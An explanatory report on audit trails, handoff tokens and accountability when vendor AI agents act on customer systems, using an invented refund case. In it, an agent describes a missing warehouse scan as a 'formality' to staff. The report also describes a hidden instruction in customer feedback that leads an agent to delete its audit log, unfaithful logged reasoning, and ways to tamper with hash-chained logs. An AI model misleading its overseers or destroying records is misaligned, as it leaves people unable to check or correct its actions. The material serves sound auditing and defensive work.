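# Audit trails, handoff tokens and accountability when AI agents act on customer systems

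## Who is involved when an AI agent acts on a customer's systems?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other programs, without a person deciding each step. Many companies buy an agent from a vendor, connect it to their order records, payment systems or mailboxes, and let it deal with customers or paperwork. When the agent changes the wrong record or sends money by mistake, somebody has to work out what it did and who must put it right. That is difficult because several companies each controlled part of the action and kept records of only their own part. Audit trails and handoff tokens can help. An audit trail is an ordered set of records from which an investigator can reconstruct the agent's actions and their context. A handoff token is a structured object, or a reference to one, that carries the state of an unfinished task to whoever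 takes it over, often a member of staff. The term "handoff token" is not standardised.

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, defines one broadly as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. This includes systems that wait for a person's approval at every step. A narrower definition covers only systems that act without a person deciding each step. Their actions are harder to investigate. A manager can ask a clerk why she issued a refund, but a language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation after the fact, which may misrepresent what drove its answer, as an opinion piece in the Observer points out.

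### A refund for a coat

In an invented example, a retailer sells clothes online and uses a vendor's AI support agent to answer shoppers. A shopper writes that she has sent back a coat and wants her €480 back. The retailer lets the agent refund up to €200 by itself, and anything above that needs staff approval. No refund is due until the warehouse has scanned the returned item.

The agent requests the refund even though there is no scan for the coat, and the retailer's system denies it. The agent then passes the case to the retailer's support staff with a short note that calls the missing scan a formality. A staff member reads the note and approves the refund. The retailer pays it, but the coat never arrives.

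At the end, the agent made a handoff, meaning it transferred an unfinished task, and the duty to continue it, to a person. The task came with two blockers, which are unmet conditions that each forbid an action until a named authority resolves them. The staff member had the authority to lift the €200 limit, but only the warehouse could establish that the coat had come back. Her approval therefore resolved only the first blocker, and the word "formality" made that easy to miss.

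### How a tool call moves money

A language model produces text. In an agent, some of that text is a tool call, which is a request to another program. A tool call follows a fixed form that gives the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. For the coat, it would give the name of the refund function, the order number and the amount. The vendor's software around the model recognises the form, attaches a credential (a key or token that identifies the caller) and sends the request to the retailer's system. That system checks whether the credential permits the action, applies the retailer's programmed rules, and either executes the request or returns an error. The result goes back to the model as more text, which the model uses to determine the next step. Once the retailer's system accepts a refund call, it changes the order record and sends an instruction to the payment company. Nobody reviews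 the refund before this happens unless someone has built in a pause for review.

Many tool calls change nothing. Before asking for the refund, the agent presumably looked up the order and the state of the return. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorts tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something outside the agent. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, collected 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, the most widely used open standard for connecting agents to other software. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

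That is the best recent figure on how far agents have gained write access, but it is based on downloads. A download is an installation, perhaps for a trial, and doesn't show how often an agent then calls the tool. Tools come bundled in packages called servers, and Stein counts one installation of a server as one use of every tool in it. Software development and other IT work account for 90% of server downloads, while business management, finance and customer service together make up 5%. The data also leave out ready-made connectors that a vendor hosts itself, which is probably how a retailer would get a support agent. The data therefore show a clear trend towards write access among developers, but we can only guess at its size among retailers.

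Stein also distinguishes narrow tools from general-purpose ones. A refund function is a narrow tool, and the retailer can limit the amount it accepts. An agent with a general-purpose tool, such as one that operates a web browser, could instead refund the coat through the page that staff use. The refund function's limit would not apply there, and the agent's clicks could look much like a person's in the retailer's logs. Over the period Stein studied, general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of the downloads of general-purpose servers involved the ability to act.

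### Whose credentials the agent uses

The agent's credential determines what it may do and whose name is recorded with the action. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, that asked organisations how they represent an agent's identity when it acts. Of those that answered, 52% use an application or workload identity (an account that belongs to a program), 43% a shared or generic service account, 36% an identity dedicated to the agent, and 31% the identity of a human user, while 12% were unsure. The shares add up to more than 100% because many organisations use more than one of these.

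If the retailer's agent runs under the login of a customer support team leader, the payment log shows the refund as her request. The agent also inherits all her permissions, which may allow refunds well above €200 unless something else enforces the limit. If the agent uses a shared service account, the log does not distinguish it from other programs that use the account. Only a dedicated identity makes the agent's actions identifiable in the records, and even then the records do not show which person or company set it to work.

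In a survey sponsored by Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, 68% of organisations could not "very clearly" distinguish what agents did from what people did. Baron's summary omits the word "very", which makes the result look worse, and Aembit has an interest in that reading. While 69% agreed at least somewhat that they can trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator, only 25% agreed strongly. In addition, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require.

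### The parties and what each controls

Seven parties had some part in the coat refund.

| Party | In the refund case | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model inside the agent | The model's general behaviour, its versions, access to it |
| Vendor | The company that built the support agent and hosts it | The agent's instructions, the software that sends its tool calls, the form of the note to staff |
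| Customer organisation | The retailer | Whether to use an agent at all, and the refund policy |
| Administrators | The retailer's employees who connected the agent | Its credentials, the €200 setting, the route by which cases reach staff |
| Staff | The person who approved | One decision, on the information in front of her |
| Outside tool providers | The payment company, the supplier of the warehouse software | How their tools work and what they check before acting |
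| End user | The shopper | What she tells the agent, and whether she posts the coat |

One company can fill several of these rows. A model developer may sell a support agent directly, and a large retailer may build its own on a rented model. Outside tool providers also vary. Stein found that banks, established software firms and open-source developers all publish tools for agents, and a retailer may have no contract with the open-source developers.

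Authority passes down through these parties. The retailer's management sets a refund policy, its administrators grant the vendor's agent a credential under that policy, and the agent uses the credential to call the refund tool. A sequence of grants like this, from a person or organisation through agents to the tool that acts, is called a delegation chain.

Information passes along the chain much less well, and the model developer perhaps knows the least. Anthropic cannot reliably group the separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, or tell whether the financial trades its model orders take place. It therefore studied tool calls one at a time. In a sample of 998,481, it estimated that 73% came from agents with a human in the loop in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls using the context visible in each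 one. In the refund case, such a classifier could have correctly recorded that a human was in the loop, but it would have had no access to what the human read.

The vendor has more information because its own software handled the denial and the note. But if the retailer's staff work in a separate ticketing system, the vendor may not know what appeared on the staff member's screen or whether the full note arrived. The payment company received a valid instruction to refund €480 and has no reason to know about the coat.

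### Why "the operator" may be several companies

People who write about agents often use "operator" to mean whoever runs the agent and can restrict or stop it. This is usually one organisation when a program runs on a company's own machines, but it is at least two for the support agent. The vendor hosts the agent and can change its instructions or shut it down for every client at once. The retailer's administrators can lower the refund limit or withdraw the credential. Without the credential, the agent may still chat with shoppers but can't access orders. The model developer can cut off access to the model. The staff member can also stop the agent in a single case by declining its request.

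Baron's survey asked how organisations contain an agent. The most common answer, at 49%, was disabling the agent's identity or revoking its tokens, which a retailer can do alone. The second, at 42%, was shutting down the computing environment in which the agent runs, which the vendor has to do if it hosts the agent.

Treating the retailer as a single party is a simplification. When Baron asked which team decides how agents log in and what they may access, 28% of organisations named security, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT, and 9% identity management. Another 9% had no clear owner for these decisions. After the coat refund, a retailer in that last group might find that nobody is sure who set the limit or who may change it.

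### Monitoring, auditing, auditability and accountability

Monitoring, auditing, auditability and accountability overlap in everyday use, but the refund case shows the differences fairly well. Monitoring means watching a system while it runs, for errors, delays or unusual volumes. On the day of the refund, it would probably have shown nothing of interest, because a denied request, a handoff, an approval and a payment are the expected steps for a large refund. Auditing means reconstructing what happened, after the event, and checking it against the rules. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit to succeed. Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain an action and bear its consequences.

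*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the last three in this way, and separates auditability from monitoring because a dashboard can record every prompt and tool name and still omit who approved what. In the paper's scheme, checking an action against a rule has three possible outcomes: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the question is undecidable because the record lacks something the rule depends on. If the retailer had stored the staff member's approval but not the note that prompted it, nobody could determine whether she knowingly waived the scan or approved because the note misled her, however many other events the system had logged.

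Nian and colleagues go further and claim that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". This is nearly true by definition, since they take accountability to mean that an auditor can determine compliance and assign responsibility from the evidence. The claim is half right in the fuller sense used here. Without records, the retailer can still bear the consequences by writing off €480 and a coat, but it cannot explain the loss, show the vendor that the vendor's agent contributed to it, or know whether the same thing will happen again tomorrow. Good records also do not make anyone accountable if no one has the job of answering for what they show.

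### Three questions about the coat

The first is what happened: which calls the agent made, what the retailer's system returned, who gave approval, and when the money left. The vendor, the retailer and the payment company each hold part of the evidence, and someone has to put it together.

The second is what the staff member was told. Nian and colleagues ask whether a disputed action complied with policy, and here the answer depends on the handoff. The agent had information that no scan existed, but the sentence the staff member received described the scan as a formality. Unless someone kept that sentence and a record of the order's state at the time, each company's log shows no fault when read alone. The vendor can show that its agent met a denial and escalated, as it should, and the retailer can show that an authorised person approved. The Observer piece describes the same pattern in an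 imagined chain of medical agents, where every company can produce a log that clears it but no log covers what passed between them.

The third question is who is accountable. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's announcement of a guide for companies that build or buy agents, answers in general terms that humans are ultimately accountable. It recommends significant checkpoints at which a person must give approval. (The guide, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), has since reached version 1.5.) The retailer had such a checkpoint, but the person there approved and the money still went out. The announcement also warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably in the past. A staff member who had read a few hundred accurate notes from this agent would have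 had little reason to doubt one more.

The word "humans" also doesn't specify which humans. Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the software company Archive360, gives the most common business answer in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*. He says that the organisation that deploys the agent must be accountable for how it is used, though a provider may share responsibility for a defect. Donna Wilczek of Basware, another software company, divides accountability further. In her view, the executive who approves an agent's role answers for that design, and an employee who reviews one exception answers only for the decision she is genuinely able to make. Both speak as executives of firms that sell to businesses, and neither is stating the law, but Wilczek's distinction fits the coat example. The staff member could decide whether €480 was an acceptable refund, but whether she could also decide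 about the scan depends on the information she had in the note and on the screen.

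## What must the record of an agent's action contain?

The staff member who approved the coat refund may remember the note she read, but the retailer needs a record of that note to check her account. Somebody has to decide what the record will contain before anything goes wrong, because later analysis cannot recover a detail that no system stored. Nian and colleagues start with the verdict that an auditor should be able to reach, then ask what evidence each part of it needs.

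The verdict has five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). The action under audit is s, c is its context, ν is the finding that it complied with or violated a stated rule, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is whatever protects the evidence from alteration. In the coat case, s is the €480 refund, and c includes the earlier denial and handoff. The finding ν is a violation, because the rule says no refund is due before the warehouse scan. The chain r runs from the payment tool back through the staff member and the agent, and σ might be a log that nobody can edit without detection.

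Each part depends on one property of the system, which Nian and colleagues call a dimension of auditability. They give every dimension two metrics.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. Record fidelity: average share of the needed fields that survive for each recorded action |
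| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows. Gap burden: total size of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of rules that the record can settle. Audit detection latency: time from a violation until the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of actions with the whole chain back to whoever started them. Attribution chain depth: average length of chain recovered |
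| Evidence integrity | Can an auditor trust the evidence? | Integrity strength: four levels, from no protection to digital signatures. Verification cost: time needed to check the whole record |

An agent's run counts as auditable when seven of these ten metrics meet thresholds that the organisation sets. The other three (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) describe how slow or laborious an audit will be. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and they have not yet audited any deployed system on all five dimensions. Their argument for exactly five dimensions is informal. For instance, they treat privacy as a constraint on how to collect evidence, but it could reasonably be a sixth dimension. The scheme is probably most useful as a checklist.

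### The coat refund in six records

The coat case has one more step, in which the agent emails the shopper to say that her money is on its way. That makes six actions that matter. Suppose that each action's record needs four fields, plus a case number that links the six records.

| Record | Fields it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Lookup | Order number, price (€480), scan status (none), time |
| 2. Denied refund | Amount requested, the €200 limit, scan status (none), time |
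| 3. Handoff | Text of the note, its recipient, the open blockers, time |
| 4. Approval | Who approved, what her screen showed, which blocker she resolved, time |
| 5. Payment | Amount, the approval behind it, scan status (none), time |
| 6. Email | Recipient, text, the payment it refers to, time |

The approval happens in the retailer's ticketing system, so it is the easiest of the six actions to lose. If nobody exports it, the record covers five of the six, an action coverage rate of about 83%. The metric weights every action equally, so losing the email would give the same score, though it would do far less damage. A retailer would do better to require 100% coverage for any action that moves money or authorises a payment, and to accept less for other actions.

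If each action is its own phase, phase coverage is also 5/6. The gap burden depends on the unit. Suppose the agent's steps took a minute in total and the case then waited 40 minutes for the staff member. The missing approval is a gap of only one step, but it covers nearly all of the case's duration. The auditor can't tell from either number whether the approval wasn't recorded or was never given. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems may need to write explicit markers when a phase begins and ends, but they leave the problem open.

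A record can also contain too little to be of much use. If the log shows only that the agent called the refund tool at 14:03, the action is covered, but an auditor cannot reconstruct it. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a reusable software pattern for audit trails that is meant to record tool calls with their parameters and the reasons for each action. The paper's sample code stores the time, the session, the function name and whether the entry came before the call, but leaves out the parameters. The sample is only a sketch, but developers copy sample code, so their logs may omit the parameters too.

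*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, lists what a tool-call record should hold: the tool selected, its schema (the definition of the inputs it accepts), the argument values, the result, and whatever later used that result. In the coat case, the last item would link the lookup's result, "no scan", to the note the agent then wrote. That link would show that the agent had the result when it called the scan a formality.

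The approval needs different fields because a person made the decision. TechTarget, a trade publisher, distinguishes an audit trail, which shows who approved something and when, from a decision trail, which also shows what the reviewer saw and what she accepted, edited or questioned. For the coat, the useful field is the content of the reviewer's screen, since it may have shown the agent's note while the order's scan status was behind another tab.

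### When one missing field blocks the check

Suppose the retailer stores all six records, but its logging software has no field for the scan status. Action coverage is then 6/6. Three of the records each lack one of their four fields, so average record fidelity is (3 × 0.75 + 3 × 1) / 6, or 87.5%. The retailer has two rules for this refund: staff must approve anything above €200, and the warehouse must have scanned the item. An auditor can use the records to check the approval rule but not the scan rule, which the refund broke. The decidability rate is therefore 1/2, even though coverage and fidelity are high.

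Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. If a field that a rule requires is missing from every record in the run that could help decide the rule, the rule is undecidable. Their two-line proof is that a rule is decidable only if the recovered fields together include every required field, which is impossible if one is missing from all of those records. They say the result isn't deep. It is useful as a warning to whoever designs the log, since storing ten times as many events does not help if the format has no place for the field.

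Much of the proof depends on the word "required". Suppose the retailer had a single rule that demanded both an approval and a scan, and the record showed that staff had declined the request. The payment would then have broken the rule whatever the scan status was, so an auditor can sometimes reach a verdict in a case that the formal scheme would class as undecidable. The auditor can't do this in the coat case, because the staff member did approve.

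The record must also include the scan status at the moment of payment, because that status determines whether the payment complied. The lookup shows that no scan existed when the agent checked, but the case then waited for a member of staff, and the coat could have reached the warehouse in the meantime. An auditor could get the status from the warehouse afterwards if its software keeps a dated history. If the software shows only the current status, a coat that arrived a week after the refund would make the payment look proper.

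This applies only to what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, meaning rules that a program can check from fields. "Staff must not receive a misleading note" is not such a rule, because a program could not determine from any field whether the word "formality" misled the staff member. The record can only preserve the sentence so that a person can judge it.

### A draft format with twelve mandatory fields

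If the vendor, the retailer and the payment company each invent their own format, someone has to translate between them after every dispute. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif, of CyberSecAI Ltd, submitted it as an individual, and the IETF has not adopted it. Version 01 is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Its cover text permits citation only as work in progress.

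Each record is a JSON object, which is text made of named fields. Twelve fields must appear in every record. The right-hand column shows their values for the denied refund.

| Field | Content | In the coat case |
|---|---|---|
| `record_id` | Unique identifier of the record | A random code |
| `timestamp` | Time of the event | 14:03:21 UTC |
| `agent_id` | Lasting identifier of the agent | The support agent |
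| `agent_version` | Version of the agent software | 4.2.0 |
| `session_id` | Identifier shared by all records of one session | A random code |
| `action_type` | One of seven types | `tool_call` |
| `action_detail` | Details that depend on the type | Name of the refund tool, digest of the parameters |
| `outcome` | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated | `denied` |
| `trust_level` | How well others have verified the agent's identity, from L0 to L4 | L2, an authority has vouched for it |
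| `parent_record_id` | Identifier of the record before | The lookup's code |
| `prev_hash` | Digest of the record before, which exposes later changes | 64 characters |
| `record_phase` | Whether the record came before, during or after the action | `pre_execution` |

There are seven action types. `tool_call` is for the agent's request, and `tool_response` is for the reply. `decision` is for the agent's own choices, such as approving or rejecting something. `delegation` is for passing work to another agent, and `escalation` is for turning to a person or a higher authority. `error` is for faults, and `lifecycle` is for the start and end of a session and changes to the agent's settings. The six coat records would become about ten, because calls and replies get separate records, and every session starts with a lifecycle record and should end with one.

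The format handles most of the coat case well, but it fits the approval badly because it has no action type for a person's decision. The draft has an optional `human_override` object that records the person's pseudonym or role and her reason, but it is meant for someone who intervenes in or overrides the agent's action, and the staff member agreed with the agent. A `decision` record of the kind "approve" describes a choice by the software, though a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a human approval. In Sharif's worked example, a payment agent transfers £500 after an "approve" decision with a confidence of 0.97, and no person takes part.

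The larger problem is that the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the trail. Parameters, replies and reasoning appear only as hashes, which are fixed-length digests computed from the original text. This protects customers' data, and anyone who still holds the original can show that it matches. But nobody can read "€480" or "no scan" from a digest. In the worked example, the sum of £500 appears only in an optional field for the estimated cost of an action. The draft requires even less detail about the handoff. An escalation record must give a reason and a recipient, but even a digest of what the recipient received is optional, so the retailer could follow the draft exactly and have no trace of the word "formality".

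Sharif proposes keeping any raw data in a separate system with its own access controls and linking it to the trail through the record identifier. This works if someone builds and maintains the second system. A smaller fix is to use the optional field that lists the reasons for a denied action as codes. None of the nine codes in the draft means "no warehouse scan", but companies may define their own. The retailer could add codes for a missing scan and an exceeded limit, which would record the reasons for the denial without any customer data. The scan status at the moment of payment would still need its own field.

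Aegis, a program by some of the same researchers as *Auditable Agents*, does the opposite. It intercepts tool calls and stores the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. An auditor could check the scan rule directly from these records if the arguments or output included the status. But the log is full of personal data, which attackers may want and data-protection law may restrict. Nian and colleagues admit they have not worked out how to keep records complete while limiting the personal data in them. For a refund, the sensible compromise is probably to store readable copies of the few fields the rules depend on and hash the rest of the conversation.

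The draft is immature in other ways too. It requires session identifiers to follow a standard pattern of hexadecimal characters, but the identifier in its own example begins with "sess-29mar", which doesn't fit that pattern. Still, a vendor and a retailer negotiating a contract could reasonably start from its twelve fields and add the ones it lacks.

### What developers and deployers should each log

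International guidance on agents divides responsibility for logging between developers and deployers. The guidance grew out of a meeting of scientists, governments and AI companies in Singapore in May 2026, and is separate from the Singapore government's own guide. It recommends that developers build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. The reasoning includes how the agent split up its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Developers should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers, the organisations that put the agent to use, should adapt the logging to their setting, protect the logs and set up alerts based on them.

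In the coat case, the vendor is the developer and the retailer is the deployer. The vendor can record the lookup, the denied request and the note on its own. But the refund rule is the retailer's, so the vendor cannot know that the scan status matters more than the colour of the coat unless the retailer tells it. Only the retailer can record the staff member's screen. This division therefore leaves most of the hard choices about what to record to the deployer, which often has less technical knowledge of the agent.

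The guidance calls for recording the reasoning itself, while Sharif's draft keeps at most a digest of it. The guidance also conflicts with the draft by calling for inputs and parameters to be captured, which the draft allows only outside the trail. A company that follows both would have two stores, a readable one under tight access control and a trail of digests for verifying it.

Records of a single case also cannot explain a change made before the case began. If the vendor had rewritten the agent's instructions a week earlier to make its handoff notes shorter and friendlier, even perfect records of the coat refund might not show this. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a trail that covers the life of the model and the system around it, from the choice of a base model through further training, evaluation and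 deployment to monitoring. One of its event types marks a change to the configuration in use, such as a new prompt template.

Their trail gives each human decision its own record, whether the decision is an approval, a waiver of a normal control, or a formal statement that a requirement has been met. The record includes the person who owns the decision, the reason, the scope, any conditions and links to supporting documents. For the retailer, it would show who let the agent refund up to €200, why, and whether anyone had considered how the agent would describe a missing scan. Where nobody clearly owns such decisions, as in some of the organisations Baron surveyed, a form that requires an owner's name would at least make the gap visible on the day of the decision.

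Nian and colleagues object that this covers the wrong life cycle for agents. Its typical events are the start of a training run or the completion of a deployment, and it has no place for a retry, a tool call with side effects or an approval within a case. They are largely right, although Ojewale and colleagues log some metadata about individual requests and recommend linking outputs to the decisions they influence. The two kinds of record can be linked if they share an identifier. An investigator could use the agent's version number in the coat records to find the deployment that put the new instructions into service, and then the person who approved it.

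Ojewale and colleagues also state that none of these trails shows that one event caused another. A trail can establish that the instructions changed on Monday and that the misleading note followed on Friday, but not that the change caused the note. The vendor could test that by running the old and new instructions on the same case many times, which requires the exact text of both.

### Does logged reasoning explain an action?

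An agent often writes out a plan before it makes a tool call, and the vendor can store this text. The plan may not give the real reason the agent called the scan a formality, because it is open to the same doubt as explanations a model gives afterwards. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026), citing 2025 work by Barez and colleagues, concludes that even an agent's plans and its stated reasons for using a tool may not determine what it does.

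Much of the evidence about such written reasoning, known as chain of thought, comes from experiments in which researchers add a hint about the answer to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, they call the reasoning unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what drove the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This objection is somewhat persuasive, since people also leave out most of what influenced them when they explain a decision. But for an audit, an omission can matter as much as a falsehood. If a shopper's angry tone made the agent more likely to give the refund and the reasoning lists only the order details, the retailer will fix the wrong thing.

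A vendor that stores only an agent's visible messages may lose information that the model wrote only in its private "thinking". Many models produce this text before the visible answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the two diverge in open-weight reasoning models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

A poker experiment shows more precisely where the link between reasoning and action weakens. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em in a simulator that supplies a reference action for every decision. Wang tested separately whether an agent's stated decision follows from its reasoning and whether the agent then does what it stated. The second step was reliable. When the agents marked their decisions with an explicit tag, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its stated decision in 0.7% of cases and DeepSeek-Reasoner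 in 1.4%. When Wang instead extracted the decisions from free text, the apparent rate of contradiction was 22–26%, mostly because of extraction errors.

The failures occurred at the first step and had no single main cause. Misapplying a rule the agent had stated accounted for a third of Haiku's interpretable errors but only 8% of DeepSeek's. When Haiku misapplied its own rule, it erred on the side of caution 99.5% of the time. A support agent may not be as cautious, because it has no chips of its own at stake and its instructions may tell it to keep shoppers happy. The finding about tags seems more likely to carry over, and it is easy to apply. A vendor can make the agent state its decision in a fixed field before each action ("request refund, €480") and store that field separately from the free text.

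*Breaking the Chain* (2026) suggests a stronger remedy. It studies tasks in which a model works from an intermediate structure, such as the entries of a marking rubric, and tests whether the final answer depends on that structure. One test was to edit the structure and check whether the answer changed to match, and often it did not. When the model instead passed the structure to an external tool, this mismatch nearly disappeared across eight models and four datasets. Some smaller models had trouble writing a correct tool call, so the method requires a model that can write one.

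For the refund, a small program would decide whether money is due. The agent passes it the price, the limit and the scan status, and the program returns yes or no. The logged arguments then explain the result, because nothing else went into it. The agent can still pass a wrong value, but an auditor can compare that value with the lookup. The program cannot prevent the misleading note to staff, which the agent writes in free text after the answer comes back.

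Logged reasoning is still worth keeping if investigators treat it as a statement to check. If the agent's plan said that the coat had been returned but the lookup showed no scan, the vendor would know where to look, whether or not that statement drove the action. But a well-written paragraph about the retailer's refund policy does not show that the policy influenced the agent.

### Security findings in six open-source projects

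To support their case that current agents fall short, Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Their scanner, which reads the code without running it, reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them (44%) as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool function accepted input from the language model without checking it.

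These are security flaws, and the scan did not test whether the projects keep adequate records. The argument for a connection is that a system with unchecked tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions, and that an auditor cannot assign responsibility among agents that do not authenticate one another. This is plausible for some flaws, but the number of flaws in a project does not show how good its logs are. Several of the six projects are also research software, which is very different from a hosted support agent with access to payments.

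The count is also uncertain. Only 134 of the 617 findings fell into the scanner's highest confidence tier. In a companion scan of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, a later version of the same tool produced 680 raw findings and automatically classed 615 of them, about 90%, as likely false positives. Most of those reflected privileges that OpenClaw deliberately grants to its extensions. The rate may differ for the six projects, but it is a reason to treat 617 as a rough signal. Nian and colleagues also built the scanner themselves, and they say independent replication would strengthen their position.

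Their comparison of eleven earlier works on evaluating, monitoring and auditing AI systems is more directly relevant to what records should contain. None of the eleven covers all five dimensions, and they score lowest on lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity. The researchers graded them against their own scheme, and the works are published designs, not products that retailers buy. Even so, the gap in lifecycle coverage is the one that matters for the coat, since existing traces seldom show the retry, approval and handoff phases.

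## What makes the record trustworthy?

Even if the vendor gives the retailer a log of the coat refund with every field filled in, the retailer has to take the vendor's word that nobody edited it after the dispute began. How far the retailer can rely on the log depends on who wrote the records, when they wrote them, and who could have changed them since.

### Who writes the record

The vendor's software around the language model, rather than the model itself, usually keeps the log, often in the same program that sends the tool calls. Sharif's draft format treats this as self-recording and permits it for agents whose identity nobody else has vouched for. For other agents, it says a separate component should write the records and sign them with its own key. That component could be a gateway through which all the agent's requests pass, a helper program that intercepts them, or an outside monitoring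 system.

An agent that keeps its own audit log could omit or alter entries, even without intending to deceive. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. The feedback contains a hidden instruction, and the agent responds by sending the database a command that deletes the audit log. If the agent's credential lets it write to the log, one malicious message from a customer could be enough to destroy the evidence.

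In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, another early Internet-Draft, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) conclude that an agent's own records can provide useful operating data but cannot alone give third parties non-repudiation, meaning evidence whose source cannot credibly deny it. They want each participant to record its own behaviour. A service would log the request it received, regardless of what the agent reported sending. In the coat example, the retailer's order system received the €480 request and denied it, so the retailer can log both events without the vendor's help. Anyone hiding the denial would then have to change the logs at both companies.

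A recorder that is separate from the agent can still have an incentive to omit or alter records, so Sharif goes too far in writing that an independent recorder has none. The gateway may belong to the vendor, which stands to lose €480 and a client. The retailer should care more about which company runs the recorder than about whether it is a separate program.

### Before or after the action

A record written after a payment can show that the payment went out and what the payment company returned, but not that anyone checked the rules first, because the software could have added the result of the check later. A pre-execution record, which the software writes before the action, can show that the decision came first, though it can't confirm that the action took place. In Sharif's draft, "success" in a pre-execution record means only that the agent had permission to proceed, so a reader could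 easily mistake it for a completed payment.

Sharif added this distinction in version 01. Under the previous version, a vendor could follow the format and still have no evidence that a policy check had ever stopped anything. The new version requires a pre-execution record whenever a decision is a denial or an escalation, or the system refuses to let the agent delegate. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, it also requires one before every payment, message or database change, which should be followed by a record of the result that points back to it.

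These rules don't cover the denied coat refund, because they apply to denials of type `decision` and the refund is recorded as a `tool_call`. Outside high-risk systems, the vendor may write that record afterwards. The same applies to the `escalation` record of the handoff. A retailer could require in its contract that the vendor record refund requests and handoffs before executing them.

The phase field is also only the recorder's claim. A vendor that writes "pre_execution" into a record an hour after the payment breaks the draft's rules, but nobody could tell from the record alone.

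### A hash chain over the refund

Even a tiny change to a record gives it a completely different digest. A hash chain uses this by storing in each record the digest of the one before, which Sharif's draft defines as

`prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))`

SHA-256 is the hash function that computes the digest, and "hex" means the digest is in hexadecimal. JCS is a fixed way of writing out a JSON object. Without it, two programs could write the same fields in different orders and get different digests.

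Suppose one log holds all six records of the coat refund. After the dispute begins, a vendor employee deletes the mention of the missing scan from record 2, so the denial seems to concern only the €200 limit. He would also have to edit the lookup, but one record is enough to show the mechanism. The digests below are invented and shortened.

| Record | Digest of the previous record, as stored | Digest of the previous record, recomputed after the edit |
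|---|---|---|
| 1. Lookup | none | none |
| 2. Denied refund | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 3. Handoff | 4b90 | **91d3** |
| 4. Approval | e2a7 | e2a7 |
| 5. Payment | 05fc | 05fc |
| 6. Email | b86d | b86d |

An auditor who recomputes the digests finds a mismatch at record 3 and knows that someone changed record 2. But if the employee can write to the whole log, he can put 91d3 into record 3. That changes the digest of record 3, so he must update record 4, and so on to record 6. Sharif estimates that preparing and hashing a record takes about 0.11 milliseconds, so the employee could repair all four links in under half a millisecond, and the chain would then pass every check.

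He could also delete the email record without changing anything else. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of a log that is both chained and signed. The checks caught changes to an entry's identity, model, timestamp, tool or arguments, but not the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

Sharif's draft partly deals with this through a closing record, which contains a digest computed over the whole session and should also give the number of records. The closing record is useful only if there is a copy that the vendor can't alter. The simplest arrangement is probably for the vendor to send the session digest to the retailer as soon as each case closes. If the session's records were edited later, they would no longer match the retailer's copy of the digest.

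### Signatures, timestamps, transparency logs and attestation

The retailer may have to convince an outsider that the digest came from the vendor, and a digital signature can do this. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. An employee of the hosting company who can edit the stored log but lacks the private key cannot produce a valid signature for the edited version. The vendor can, because in Sharif's draft the agent normally signs with its own key, which the vendor's software holds. A signature therefore commits the vendor to the version it hands over, but the vendor could have rewritten and re-signed the log before handing it over.

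An outside timestamp makes rewriting harder. The recorder sends a digest to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed statement of when it received the digest. If the vendor did this for the denial at 14:03, it cannot edit the record on Friday and get a new timestamp for 14:03. The retailer could also compare the timestamp on a pre-execution record with the payment company's clock, which would expose a record that the vendor wrote too late. Sharif puts the delay at 50–200 milliseconds per request and recommends sending records in batches. However, the authority doesn't check what it stamps, so a vendor could have two versions of the denial stamped at 14:03 and later produce the more convenient one.

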